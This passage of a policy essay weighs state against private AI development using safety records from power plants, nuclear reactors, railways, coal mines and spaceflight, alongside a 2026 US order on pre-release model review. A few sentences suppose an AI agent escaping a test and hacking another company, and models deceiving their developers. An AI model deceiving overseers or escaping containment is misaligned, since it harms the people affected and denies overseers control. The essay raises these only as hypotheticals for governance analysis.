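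The same order also created the voluntary channel for early government access. The access period ends when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who may get the model well before the public does. The order doesn't require the agencies to publish the framework for these reviews, so they can withhold it along with the benchmark.

An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days for review. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), Trump had worried that it would make American companies lose their lead over China, and the final order cut the period to 30 days. This is one of the clearest signs so far of international rivalry weakening a government's own precaution, though general opposition to regulation probably contributed. But the government acted in the first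 place because it was alarmed. In April, Anthropic had limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because of the model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

Soon after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources, but a public letter supports the story. On 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the national cyber director and the White House science adviser asking them to let the centre resume publication, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

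Senator Ted Budd argued that publication helps America compete. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, that CAISI published on 1 May. The pause therefore also stopped the public from getting the centre's findings about foreign models that American businesses can download and use.

An order about cyber capabilities apparently led the government to stop publishing a civilian agency's model reviews altogether, even though it hadn't built these models and had no failures of its own to hide. Companies could still publish their own test results, but the public lost an official source that might have contradicted them. If the government had owned the models, it would also have had a reason to want the results to look good.

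### What secrecy protects

Some of this secrecy is sensible. A report that explains exactly how a model broke into a power company's network would help criminals do the same. Testers have good reason to keep their questions private, because developers who know them can train a model to pass the test without making it any safer. A company might also respond to a published threshold by staying just below it.

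Some tests can only be done in secret. Judging whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon requires knowing which answers are correct, and much of that knowledge is classified. A company couldn't lawfully run this test on its own. Since 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic on the problem.

Secrecy can also help prevent the theft of AI models, which worries Aschenbrenner. The Manhattan Project shows both the value and the limits of restricting what each scientist knows. Oppenheimer insisted that scientists at Los Alamos be free to discuss one another's work, which helped them solve problems quickly. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Tighter restrictions might have reduced what he could reveal, but not by much, since he worked on the design himself.

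These reasons justify hiding test questions, attack methods and model weights, but they hardly justify hiding the fact that an accident happened, how many people it hurt, or whether the project stopped work afterwards. Governments have hidden such facts about accidents too, as the Soviet Union did for three decades after the 1957 explosion at its Mayak plutonium plant. American rules forbid officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but most of the people who would have to enforce this are inside the same system.

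### What a company may hide and a classified programme must hide

Companies also hide a lot. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing valuable shares. A company can treat its training methods as trade secrets, decide which tests to run, and publish only the flattering results. SB 53 only partly limits this. It counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, though it has a separate category for models that deceive their developers in ways that materially raise the risk of catastrophe. An agent that escaped from a test and hacked another company without hurting anyone might not qualify.

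The reports California receives are exempt from its public records law. Starting in 2027, the state will publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies. The public may learn little more about some corporate incidents than about classified ones, but at least one authority outside the company will know about them.

| Information | Large AI company under SB 53 | Classified federal programme |
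|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments of a new model | Publishes a summary at release, and must explain any redactions as far as it safely can | Must withhold whatever officials have classified |
| Risks from models used in-house | Sends the state a confidential summary, normally every three months | Has no duty to tell the state |
| A critical safety incident | Tells the state within 15 days, or an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Reports to its superiors and any cleared overseers |
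| Redacted details | Keeps them for five years | Keeps them secret until officials declassify them |
| Employees who go to the press | May risk their jobs or a lawsuit | May go to prison if they reveal classified information |

A company is also freer to share information it has kept secret. If its executives decide that a rival urgently needs to know about a flaw in a common safety technique, they can tell the rival the same day. The manager of a classified project would commit a crime by doing so without permission. A company in a hybrid programme might need the government's permission to warn its own commercial engineers about a fault that its cleared engineers had found in the same model.

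Independent oversight is still possible when a project is classified. Congress can give cleared inspectors the power to enter a secret project and stop its work, and its intelligence and defence committees can receive secret briefings. But fewer people often have access as the work becomes more sensitive. For some special access programmes, the defence secretary can waive the normal reports to Congress and inform only the chair and the senior opposition member of each defence committee. These legislators can ask questions, but they can't share technical details with an outside AI researcher who might notice problems with the answers.

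## Statistics on public and private operators, including nuclear power

Secrecy and legal exemptions can keep regulators out of a state programme altogether. In ordinary industries, however, the same regulator often oversees both government-owned and privately owned plants, so researchers can test whether public ownership by itself makes an operator more careful.

### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

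The political scientists Konisky and Teodoro, in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2015), compared how often public and private facilities broke two American environmental laws. They expected public facilities to break them more often, because a private company can usually recover the cost of new equipment from its customers, while the manager of a city power plant has to persuade politicians to raise prices or taxes. Penalties also have less effect on public bodies. A city's fines are paid by the people the regulator is trying to protect, and no regulator can credibly threaten to shut down a town's only water supplier.

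Public bodies can also ask politicians to change the rules. In the 1970s the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a legal battle over its Tellico Dam, which threatened a protected fish. Congress then exempted the dam from the law. James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal reviewed similar cases in 1977 and concluded that "Large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible."

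Konisky and Teodoro used Clean Air Act records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and Safe Drinking Water Act records on 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. They adjusted the comparison for each facility's size, its previous violations, its state, the year, and local incomes, poverty and unemployment. For power plants and hospitals they also adjusted for earlier inspections, since inspectors find more violations where they look more often.

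| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Out of compliance with the Clean Air Act during the year | 9% more likely | About 1 percentage point |
| High-priority violator of the Clean Air Act | 20% more likely | About 1 percentage point |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | 0.02 a year |
| Monitoring violations in drinking water | 29% more | 0.18 a year |

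The percentages make the gaps look larger than they are. About 11% of power plants and hospitals were out of compliance in a typical year, so a 9% increase adds only about one percentage point. For water, the gap is one extra health violation per utility every 50 years, and one extra monitoring violation, such as a missed test or a late report, every five or six years.

Regulators were also more lenient with public owners. They were about 20% less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital that broke the Clean Air Act than a private one. They were slightly less likely to impose any sanction on public power plants and hospitals, or to take formal action against public water utilities, but those differences could be due to chance.

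Some evidence casts doubt on the compliance gap. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility that reports under the federal air rules, the gap was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the facilities were so different. In an earlier study of water systems, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro consider those results broadly consistent with their own. But the true gap could also be wider than the official data indicate, because regulators who are more lenient with public bodies may record fewer of their violations.

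Local governments owned more than 90% of the public facilities, although most of the public hospitals belonged to states or the federal government. A city can't exempt itself from federal law or classify its accident reports. Federal facilities showed a similar pattern, but there were only 137 of them, and they supplied electricity, health care and water rather than competing with a foreign rival.

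A national AI project would differ from a city power plant in two ways that would have opposite effects on safety. A government determined to win a race would probably fund its project well, so managers wouldn't have to skip precautions because voters refused to pay for them. But the project's regulator, if it had one, would find it even harder to penalise. Konisky cautioned against treating the results as a simple argument for privatisation, which can reduce accountability, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*. He suggested stronger incentives for public agencies and more help with compliance as alternatives.

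### The sale of American nuclear reactors

A nuclear reactor can cause a disaster in a few hours, while polluted air and water do harm gradually. In the United States, one regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), oversees both public and private reactor owners. However, the best-known study of these reactors compares two kinds of owners, both mostly private.

Until the late 1990s, most American reactors belonged to utilities, and state commissions set the utilities' prices high enough to cover their costs. If a reactor broke down, the utility got electricity elsewhere and could usually charge customers for the extra expense. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that charged market prices for power. These companies earned nothing from a reactor while it was off. At $50 per megawatt-hour,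 a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $1.2 million in sales each day it is off.

The sales could have affected safety either way. The new owners might put off repairs to keep a reactor running, or they might maintain it better because a serious fault could close it for months. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this using *difference-in-differences*, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose reactors that changed owners went from ten malfunctions a year to six, while the others went from nine to seven. The first group had four fewer and the second had two fewer, so the estimated effect of the sales is two fewer malfunctions a year. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales.

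Hausman found that the sold reactors improved on four measures: unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. The reactors' record didn't get worse even though they ran for more of the year, which gave them more opportunity to have accidents.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the data on unplanned emergency shutdowns. After they corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods, the improvement was much smaller and less statistically significant, and it was robustly insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms in the same journal. The correction undermines the claim that the sales made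 reactors safer, but Lei and Tsai didn't find that the sales made reactors more dangerous.

Even the original result would not have shown that private owners are safer than the state, because most of the sellers were private companies too. Americans call such companies "public utilities" because they serve the public, so the study is easy to misread. A few sellers were state-owned, such as the New York Power Authority, which sold two reactors in 2000. But the main change was that the owners now lost money when a reactor stopped.

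Hausman (2014) cautioned in an article for a London School of Economics blog that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, so the study assumes that reactors with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a large one. She added that owners don't bear the full cost of a catastrophe, because the law limits their liability. She also thinks the competitive owners took care largely because the regulator could shut down an unsafe plant, and that an owner who expected to close a reactor soon might skip repairs.

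An owner with little future revenue to protect might behave the same way in AI. A company about to run out of money, or one that expected to lose the race if it waited another month, would have less reason to worry about being shut down later. A government that believed its survival depended on the next few months would be in a similar position.

Reactor performance across countries doesn't consistently favour public or private owners. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) compared the share of time that reactors in 38 countries were available to produce power, and found that market reforms were associated with large improvements in the United States and Canada but modest or no improvements elsewhere. French reactors, run by a national monopoly, were more reliable than American ones in the early decades, but from 2009 to 2018 they were available 73% of the time, compared with 92% in the United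 States.

Reliability isn't the same as safety, though. A precaution can lower availability figures, as it did in 2016 when the French regulator ordered several reactors to shut early so that engineers could check the steel in their steam generators. Counts of safety events are also hard to compare between countries. French operators report about 12,000 events a year, of which 600 to 800 count as significant for nuclear safety, yet few or none of these appear in the international database, according to *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*. A higher count may mean that a country or company is more dangerous, or only that it reports incidents more honestly.

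### Railways before and after privatisation

Railways provide a more direct test of state ownership. State-owned British Rail ran Britain's main lines until April 1994, when the government split it into about 100 organisations and began to privatise them. Critics feared that private operators would spend less on safety and that important information would get lost between the new companies.

In *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, Evans (2007) estimated how many accidents would have happened without privatisation. British Rail had been getting safer for decades, so he assumed that its trend from 1967 to 1993 would have continued. He then compared the projected number of accidents with the actual number over the next nine or ten years.

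| Type of accident | Yearly change under British Rail, per train-kilometre | Expected after privatisation | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal personal accidents, such as a train hitting someone | −3.6% | 319 | 209 |
| Fatal train collisions and derailments | −5.0% | 10.8 | 9 |
| Fatal collisions with road vehicles | −1.5% | 43.5 | 28 |
| Significant train accidents, mostly non-fatal | −4.3% | 1,146 | 915 |

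The private railway had fewer accidents than expected in every category, but the difference was statistically significant only for personal accidents and significant train accidents. Evans doesn't claim that privatisation caused the improvement. British Rail might also have done better than its own trend, for instance by adopting new technology.

Collisions and derailments killed 59 people, compared with the roughly 40 Evans expected. The 1999 crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 of them. The journalist Christian Wolmar argued that this accident and another at Hatfield in 2000 wouldn't have happened under British Rail. In *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (OECD, 2010), Evans calls this plausible but points out that British Rail might have had other accidents instead. People can study the accidents that happened after a change but not the ones it prevented, so case histories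 tend to make any change look harmful. Histories of state weapons programmes have the same bias.

The number of railway inspectors also rose. Britain's Railway Inspectorate had about 35 staff for most of the 1980s and about 200 by 2006, when a new accident investigation branch employed another 45. Evans attributes most of this increase to the restructuring, which created many more companies to check. Before the restructuring, governments in many countries had done little to regulate their railways from outside and had expected state operators to regulate themselves. The British evidence therefore compares private operators under a growing inspectorate with a state operator under a small one.

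New equipment also helped. By 2010, no train passing a red signal had caused a fatal accident since Ladbroke Grove, and Evans credited an automatic braking system that operators had installed in the meantime. Fatal train accidents remained rare for years, with RSSB's *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25* listing one in 2007, one in 2020 and one in 2024. But White's *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire* reports that on 19 June 2026 a train passed a red signal near Elstow and hit a stationary one, killing its driver and injuring more than 160 people. Investigators are still examining the cause.

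Japan broke up its state railway and began to privatise it in 1987. Accidents per train-kilometre had been falling by 5% a year, and afterwards they fell slightly faster than that trend, though the difference was not statistically significant. However, the analysis counts accidents, not deaths. Pressure to keep to a schedule can also make a private company dangerous even when its average record is good. In 2005 a train belonging to one of the new companies derailed at Amagasaki, killing 107 people. The driver had been speeding to make up a delay, and investigators criticised the humiliating retraining that the company imposed on drivers who made mistakes.

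American railroads were already mostly private, but their record shows how financial trouble can affect safety. According to Ian Savage's study of the industry, struggling railroads in the 1960s cut investment in their track while running heavier wagons on it, and broken rails caused many more derailments. Between 1970 and 1980, the government gave railroads more freedom to set prices and expanded the federal safety regulator's powers. Safety then improved, partly because the companies had more money to invest and partly because the regulator made sure they invested it.

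Evidence from other industries is limited. Matt Egan and colleagues searched for studies of how privatisation affected health and safety in developed countries. They found 13,532 that might be relevant, but only 11 met their standards, and none of those provided robust evidence that injuries had increased.

### State and township coal mines in China

From 1990 to 2010, large state-owned coal mines in China had lower accident rates than small local mines run by towns, according to *Application of Gray Markov SCGM(1,1)c Model to Prediction of Accidents Deaths*. The state mines used machines to cut the coal, while many of the small ones used explosives and had less capable managers. The state mines' lower rates could therefore come from their size and equipment, which any rich owner could provide, rather than from state ownership.

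One province in southeastern China shows how hard it is to separate these causes. *Multi-dimensional safety risk assessment on coal mines under the profitability dilemma* reports that the province's seven state mines have an average capacity of 387,000 tons a year, compared with 86,700 tons for its 24 private mines. Even the state mines are small by national standards, and only one has a mechanised coal face. The province also has difficult geology. In 2020 it produced 0.08% of China's coal but had 2.2% of the country's mining deaths, so its death rate per ton was about 27 times the national average. Anyone comparing state and private mines without accounting for such differences could easily mistake the effect of geology for the effect of ownership.

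*Variance Analysis in China’s Coal Mine Accident Studies Based on Data Mining* reports that China's annual coal mining deaths fell from 6,458 to 191 over nearly 20 years. During this period the authorities closed or merged many small mines and managed safety more strictly. One southeastern province went from 885 mines in 2005 to 31 in 2020.

This is evidence that a determined government can make a dangerous industry much safer, at least when the government wants the industry's output but doesn't think its own survival depends on getting it immediately. It is weaker evidence for government ownership of AI, because a township mine is most like a small AI developer with poor equipment, whereas frontier AI companies are already large and technically capable.

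### Three severe reactor accidents

Three accidents at civil power reactors dominate the public debate about nuclear safety. Private companies owned the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, while the Soviet state owned Chernobyl. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl accidents began with events inside the plants, which human error made worse, while an earthquake and tsunami set off the Fukushima accident.

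At Three Mile Island, on 28 March 1979, pumps failed and a relief valve stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A misleading indicator light suggested that the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and reduced the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted. President Carter's commission blamed poor training, confusing controls and a failure to share experience. In 1977 a valve had also stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators had made the same mistake, but nobody had passed on a clear warning. The commission also criticised the NRC for being too preoccupied with licensing new plants. Stricter regulation followed, though Republicans in Congress attacked it in the 1990s, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*.

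The Chernobyl accident, on 26 April 1986, happened during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps in an emergency. A grid controller in Kyiv had delayed the test for about nine hours because the region needed electricity, so a night shift that hadn't prepared for the test had to run it. The operators disabled safety systems and ran the reactor in an unstable state. When they pressed the shutdown button, the control rods briefly increased the power because of their design, and the reactor exploded.

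Soviet officials first blamed the operators for the Chernobyl accident, but in 1992 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. Engineers had noticed the control-rod effect at a reactor in Lithuania in 1983, but the instructions at Chernobyl didn't explain the danger. The advisory group also found that the Soviet regulator lacked independence.

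On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the generators that powered the cooling systems at the Fukushima nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated in 2008 that a wave could exceed 15 metres, far higher than the plant could withstand, but had not strengthened its defences. A commission set up by the Japanese parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. TEPCO had repeatedly persuaded regulators to delay or weaken safety requirements, and the main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

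Japan's nuclear industry therefore partly resembled a hybrid programme. The government set the goal of expanding nuclear power, private companies built and ran the reactors, and neither wanted the public to think the reactors were unsafe. A government that relied on an AI company for its national strategy might also hesitate to find that the company's models were dangerous.

Another private plant, Onagawa, was closer to the centre of the earthquake than Fukushima and faced a tsunami of about 13 metres. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it on higher ground, and its reactors shut down safely. Both companies were private and operated under the same regulator and laws, so public or private ownership does not explain the difference between them.

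Three accidents are far too few to show whether the state or private companies run reactors more safely. If each had run half of the world's reactors and was equally safe, there would still be a one-in-four chance that all three accidents happened to the same kind of owner. With two accidents at private plants and one at a state plant, the 95% confidence interval for the private risk would run from about a tenth of the state risk to more than 100 times it.

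The result also depends on whether one counts reactors or deaths. Private owners had four of the five reactors that melted or were destroyed in the three accidents, and the state had the fifth, at Chernobyl. But about 30 people died at Chernobyl within months from the explosion or acute radiation sickness, while nobody died of either in the other two accidents.

### Independent inspectors and the cost of stopping

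These comparisons suggest that ownership may matter less than whether an independent regulator can force an operator to stop, and how much the operator would lose by stopping. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) provides some direct evidence about regulation. American reactors that had longer operating-licence reviews later reported fewer safety events, even after adjustment for many other differences. Reviewers may have found faults that would otherwise have caused trouble, but a correlation can't prove this.

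A strong regulator can also restrain a state owner. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the federal government owns, shut down all five of its operating reactors after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and some of the authority's employees raised safety concerns. One reactor didn't restart until 2007. The authority needed approval from the NRC, a separate federal agency, to run its reactors, and it had no national-security exemption. Most plans for a secret AI project don't include a comparable agency.

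Because shutdowns are expensive, an operator has a reason to prevent faults that would close the plant, but also a reason to resist closing it to look for them. In late 2001 the NRC wanted Davis-Besse to shut down by the end of the year so that inspectors could check for cracks. The owner objected, and they agreed that the reactor could run until mid-February. After the shutdown, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The plant stayed closed for two years. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had influenced the decision to wait.

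A frontier AI company would face a similar choice if a regulator could take its model off the market. It would lose sales every day the model was unavailable, so it would try to avoid incidents that might lead to a ban, but it might also argue that a suspicious test result didn't justify one. In a state-led race, a halt would shrink the project's lead instead of its revenue. Its leaders would also want to avoid accidents that led to a halt, but they could carry on after an accident if they alone decided whether to halt.

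A hybrid programme could weaken the financial incentive further. Many government contracts reimburse a company's costs and add a fee, much as price regulation did for American utilities. A contractor paid this way loses little money during a pause, so it has less reason to resist pausing, but also less reason to prevent the faults that lead to pauses.

Unlike AI developers, reactor owners also face a natural penalty for accidents. A meltdown destroys an asset worth billions of dollars, whoever owns it and whether or not a regulator intervenes, and even a minor fault can force a reactor to shut down. A model that escapes from a test still works afterwards, and its developer can usually resume training within days. Unless someone outside the programme can order it to stop, a public or private AI developer may lose very little from an accident that falls short of a disaster.

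## Accident records in state and private spaceflight

Space agencies and companies both have a strong reason to prevent serious accidents, which usually destroy the spacecraft. Crewed spaceflight is one of the few dangerous technologies that rival states have raced to develop in public. Investigators of several accidents have documented which hazards people knew about beforehand and why managers accepted them.

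The table covers flights up to 25 November 2026, when China launched Shenzhou-24 (Xinhua, *China launches Shenzhou-24 spaceship to Tiangong space station with first foreign astronaut*, 2026). The latest Crew Dragon launch was on 1 October (Low, *NASA’s SpaceX Crew-13 Launches to International Space Station*, 2026). The last column gives the range of loss rates that fit each record at the 95% confidence level.

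| Spacecraft | Operator | Crewed flights | Fatal flights | Deaths | Possible loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz | Soviet Union, then Russia | 157 | 2 | 4 | 0.2–4.5% |
| Space Shuttle | NASA | 135 | 2 | 14 | 0.2–5.2% |
| Shenzhou | China | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0–15% |
| Crew Dragon | SpaceX | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0–13% |
| New Shepard | Blue Origin | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0–16% |
| SpaceShipTwo | Scaled Composites, then Virgin Galactic | About 20 under rocket power, 12 of them above 80 km | 1 | 1 | 0.1–25% |

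The Soyuz and Shenzhou totals include three spacecraft that launched without crews and brought home crews whose own vehicles were damaged. New Shepard and SpaceShipTwo make *suborbital* flights, which go up and come down without reaching the much higher speed needed to orbit the Earth.

### What the flight counts can show

The Shuttle lost two of its 135 flights, or about 1.5%. With so few losses, the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.2% to 5.2%.

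For a vehicle with no losses, statisticians use the *rule of three* to estimate an upper limit on the loss rate. If the chance of loss on any one flight is *p*, the chance of *n* safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so a higher loss rate would make the clean record surprising. After 20 safe flights, the rule gives an upper limit of 15%, and the exact figure is 14%.

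Crew Dragon's clean record doesn't show that it is safer than the Shuttle. A vehicle with a loss rate of 1.5% would have a 73% chance of completing 21 flights safely, and it would take about 200 safe flights in a row to make a rate that high unlikely. The Shuttle flew safely 24 times before it lost Challenger, and another 87 times before it lost Columbia.

All 19 people who have died on flights that reached space, or were meant to, were in state vehicles. But states have flown 364 of the 417 crewed spaceflights, including all the early ones. Five of those 364 flights killed their crews, and at that rate the 22 private orbital flights would have had only 0.3 fatal accidents on average.

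The calculation also assumes that a vehicle's risk never changes. Both fatal Soyuz flights were among the first ten with a crew, and nobody has died on the 147 since, which suggests a recent loss rate below about 2%. A state owned Soyuz throughout. Soyuz also benefited from an escape system, which in 1983 pulled a crew clear of a rocket burning on the pad two seconds before it exploded. The Shuttle had no comparable system.

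These figures can rule out a very dangerous vehicle, but they can't rank states against companies. The accident investigations are more useful for that.

### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died in a fire inside their Apollo capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA had filled the capsule with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and ordinary materials such as Velcro burn fiercely in those conditions. The hatch opened inwards, so the pressure inside the capsule held it shut.

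Four months before a fire killed the Apollo 1 crew during a launch rehearsal, Hilliard Paige, an executive at General Electric, warned NASA's Apollo spacecraft manager, Joseph Shea, that the first fire in a spacecraft might well be fatal. The astronauts had also complained about flammable material in the cabin, and Shea had told the contractor to remove it, but much of it was still there when the fire started. Shea thought NASA could prevent a fire from starting. All 16 crewed Mercury and Gemini flights had used pure oxygen without a cabin fire, and a mixed atmosphere would have made the spacecraft heavier and more complicated. NASA didn't class the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel.

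The Soviet Union lost a cosmonaut three months later. It had flown nobody for two years, while the United States had flown ten Gemini crews, and Soviet leaders wanted a spectacular mission in which two Soyuz craft would dock. In three uncrewed tests of the new spacecraft, the first craft went out of control, the second test ended with an explosion on the launch pad, and the third craft came back with a hole burned through its heat shield.

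Vladimir Komarov took off alone in Soyuz 1 on 23 April 1967. A solar panel failed to open, so controllers cancelled a planned second launch and brought him back early. His main parachute then stuck in its container, the reserve tangled, and he died when the capsule hit the ground. There is only weak evidence for the popular story that engineers had reported 203 faults and political leaders had ignored them. General Nikolai Kamanin, who oversaw the cosmonauts, wrote in his diary that he doubted the flight would fully succeed, though he saw no strong enough reason to object. Nobody seems to have foreseen the parachute failure, but earlier failed tests were a good reason to expect undiscovered faults.

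Both countries then stopped flying crews, the United States for about 20 months and the Soviet Union for 18. NASA rebuilt the capsule and still landed on the Moon in 1969, before President Kennedy's deadline. It therefore won the race despite a long safety halt, although the Soviet halt helped. An AI project with a shorter lead might not expect to halt for that long and still win.

### Challenger and Columbia

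Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, 73 seconds after launch, killing seven people. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber O-rings were supposed to form a seal. O-rings had been damaged on earlier flights and sealed less well in the cold. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, warned his managers in writing that a failure could cost lives.

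On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 12°C. After NASA managers objected strongly, Thiokol's senior managers conferred privately, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. It was about 2°C the next morning. The presidential commission on the accident found that Thiokol had changed its position "in order to accommodate a major customer", and that the top NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the dispute. A contractor's engineers can therefore be right about a danger and still fail to stop a state programme, because their employer wants to keep the contract.

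NASA also planned to increase Shuttle missions from nine in 1985 to 24 a year by 1990. Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, found that some managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. Over the whole program, about 1 in 68 flights ended in the loss of a Shuttle.

Columbia's crew of seven died on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing, and hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry. Engineers saw the impact on film the day after launch and asked for pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, ended the effort to get them. Foam had hit earlier Shuttles without causing a disaster, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.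 They also assumed that the crew couldn't repair serious damage, although investigators later thought a repair or a rescue by another Shuttle might have been possible.

The investigators linked these attitudes partly to NASA's promise to complete the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. Managers had a screensaver that counted down to that date. Treating the foam as a serious danger could have grounded the Shuttles and made the deadline impossible to meet.

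NASA's deadlines before the Challenger and Columbia accidents came from its own promises to politicians and customers, not from a race against an enemy. A government programme can therefore cut safety to meet a schedule even without a rival. A state-led race to build advanced AI would add military pressure.

### SpaceShipTwo and Starliner

SpaceShipTwo was a rocket plane with a tail that swung upwards to slow it on its way down. On a test flight on 31 October 2014, co-pilot Michael Alsbury unlocked the tail too early, while the rocket was firing. Air pressure forced the tail up, and the vehicle broke apart. Alsbury died, and the pilot survived with serious injuries.

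The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, put most of the blame on Scaled Composites, the company that built and tested the plane. Scaled had not considered that a pilot might unlock the tail at the wrong moment, although this mistake alone could destroy the plane. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had noticed that Scaled's hazard analysis didn't deal properly with human error, but it waived that requirement even though Scaled hadn't asked for a waiver. The NTSB found that FAA managers had discouraged some technical questions, and that staff felt pressure to decide on permits within 120 days.

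NASA hired Boeing to develop the Starliner capsule for flights to the space station. On its first crewed flight, in June 2024, five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and for a time it could not fully control its movement. The astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, docked after controllers got four of the thrusters working again.

The Space Review's *We failed them* describes NASA's investigation of Boeing's Starliner, which found that the danger from its thrusters was known. Thrusters had failed on both uncrewed test flights, and tests before 2019 had shown that they might overheat. NASA accepted the risk without solving the problem. Some of the 66 people interviewed felt that they had to prove Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. The investigators of both Shuttle accidents had criticised NASA for reversing the burden of proof in the same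 way.

The pressure came partly from a reasonable policy of having two companies able to carry astronauts, which NASA admitted had influenced engineering decisions. For 41 months of the five years before the flight, a planned launch was no more than six months away. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, blamed more than 30 launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026). Boeing also had reason to hurry because its contract had a fixed price and it had already lost more than $1 billion on the project.

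But NASA eventually decided to bring Starliner back empty, and the astronauts returned on a Crew Dragon in March 2025. During Starliner's descent another thruster failed, leaving only one that could do the same job. If that one had also failed with people on board, they would have died. NASA's policy of having two suppliers encouraged it to take a risk, but also gave it a safe way to bring the astronauts home. A government with a single AI project would have no substitute if its model looked unsafe.

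NASA published 312 pages about the failure, including harsh criticism of its own managers, which would have been hard in a classified programme. But it blacked out many technical details, partly to protect Boeing's commercial secrets. A hybrid programme can therefore be subject to both state and commercial secrecy.

### Who decides that a flight is safe enough

NASA both buys its astronauts' flights and certifies the vehicles. This gives it the expertise and bargaining power to demand changes, but also a reason to approve a vehicle it needs, and no outside regulator can overrule NASA.

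The FAA licenses private spaceflights mainly to protect people on the ground and in other aircraft. Since 2004, a law has barred it, with a few exceptions, from proposing rules to protect the people on board, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*. One exception lets it act on a design feature that has killed or seriously injured someone. Companies must explain the risks to their passengers, including that the government hasn't certified the vehicle as safe, and passengers must consent in writing.

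Congress meant this "learning period" to be temporary but has extended it repeatedly, and it is now due to end on 1 January 2028. The FAA told Congress in 2023 that the agency and the industry were ready for a new safety framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* reports that an industry committee disagreed in April 2025, arguing that the industry "remains in an early development phase". The Alliance for Space Development, an advocacy group, wants at least eight more years, according to its *ASD Primary Objectives*.

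The industry reasonably argues that rules written too early could lock in a poor design. With so few flights, regulators also have little accident data. But a lack of accident data could justify waiting indefinitely, because a safe industry has few accidents. Informed consent also suits spaceflight better than AI, since most of the people an AI accident might hurt would never have agreed to the risk.

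### Crew Dragon and tests without a crew

SpaceX owns and operates Crew Dragon, but the vehicle's safety record reflects both company and government work. NASA paid for much of the development, set the safety requirements and certified the vehicle in 2020. Fourteen of its 21 crewed flights carried crews for NASA. Passengers on the other seven benefited from the same engineering, which the FAA could not have required.

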